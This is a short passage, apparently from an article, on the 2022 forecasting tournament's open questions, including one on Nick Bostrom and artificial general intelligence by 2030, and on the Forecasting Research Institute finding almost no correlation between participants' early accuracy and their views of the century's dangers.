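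Most of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions are still open, and the next group comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results so far don't show whose long-term views to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be.
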